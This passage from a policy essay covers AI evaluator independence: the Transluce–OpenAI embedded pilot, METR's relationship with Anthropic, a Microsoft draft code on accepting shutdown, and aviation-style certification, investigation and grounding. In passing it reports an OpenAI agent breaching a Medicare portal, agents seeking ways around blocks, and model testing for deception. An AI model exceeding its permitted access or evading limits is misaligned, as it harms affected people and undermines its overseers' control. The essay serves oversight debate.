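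The nonprofit lab Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will see at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but may not publish results about it. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a release, so an evaluator's finding could lead to a veto from within the organisation.

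Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Gyges (2026) is more critical in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also has only about 35 employees, acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and uses those companies' models for free in its research.

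Since Gyges wrote this in September, METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on the warning threshold and disclosed that the company had removed key evidence. An evaluator with no independence would be unlikely to do either. The point about authority still stands, however. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

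These evaluators study model developers, so none of them would look at the shop's support agent, even though its tools, limits and approval steps largely determine what it can damage. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the related point that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, describes how a model should act when it meets a limit. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would help with agents that look for a way around whatever blocks them. But the draft gives nobody the power to stop a company from widening an agent's permissions, and a model trained on it might not always comply. Microsoft was not yet using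 the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### The certificate, the investigation and the grounding

An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer needs approval to change the certified design. The regulator can ask questions at both points, even if the manufacturer's answers are incomplete. AI agents have no general equivalent. A company can give an agent write access to its customer records without showing anyone a safety assessment.

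International rules require the country where a fatal airline crash happened to investigate it. Investigators who work for neither the manufacturer nor the airline recover the flight recorders and publish a report, as they did after the Lion Air crash. No standing body has that job for AI. OpenAI itself investigated its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 makes large developers report critical ones to the state, but it doesn't create an independent investigator. Transluce and others investigate incidents, but they lack an accident agency's legal right to the evidence.

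Aviation regulators can also ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The position for AI is less clear than it was a year ago. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

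Governments can sometimes take a model out of service, but the American action relied on export law, not on a published safety standard specifying what a company must fix before its model can return. Both powers also apply to whole models. Withdrawing one would stop thousands of harmless agents along with the dangerous one, while an agent with excessive permissions could keep running on a different model. If a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies.
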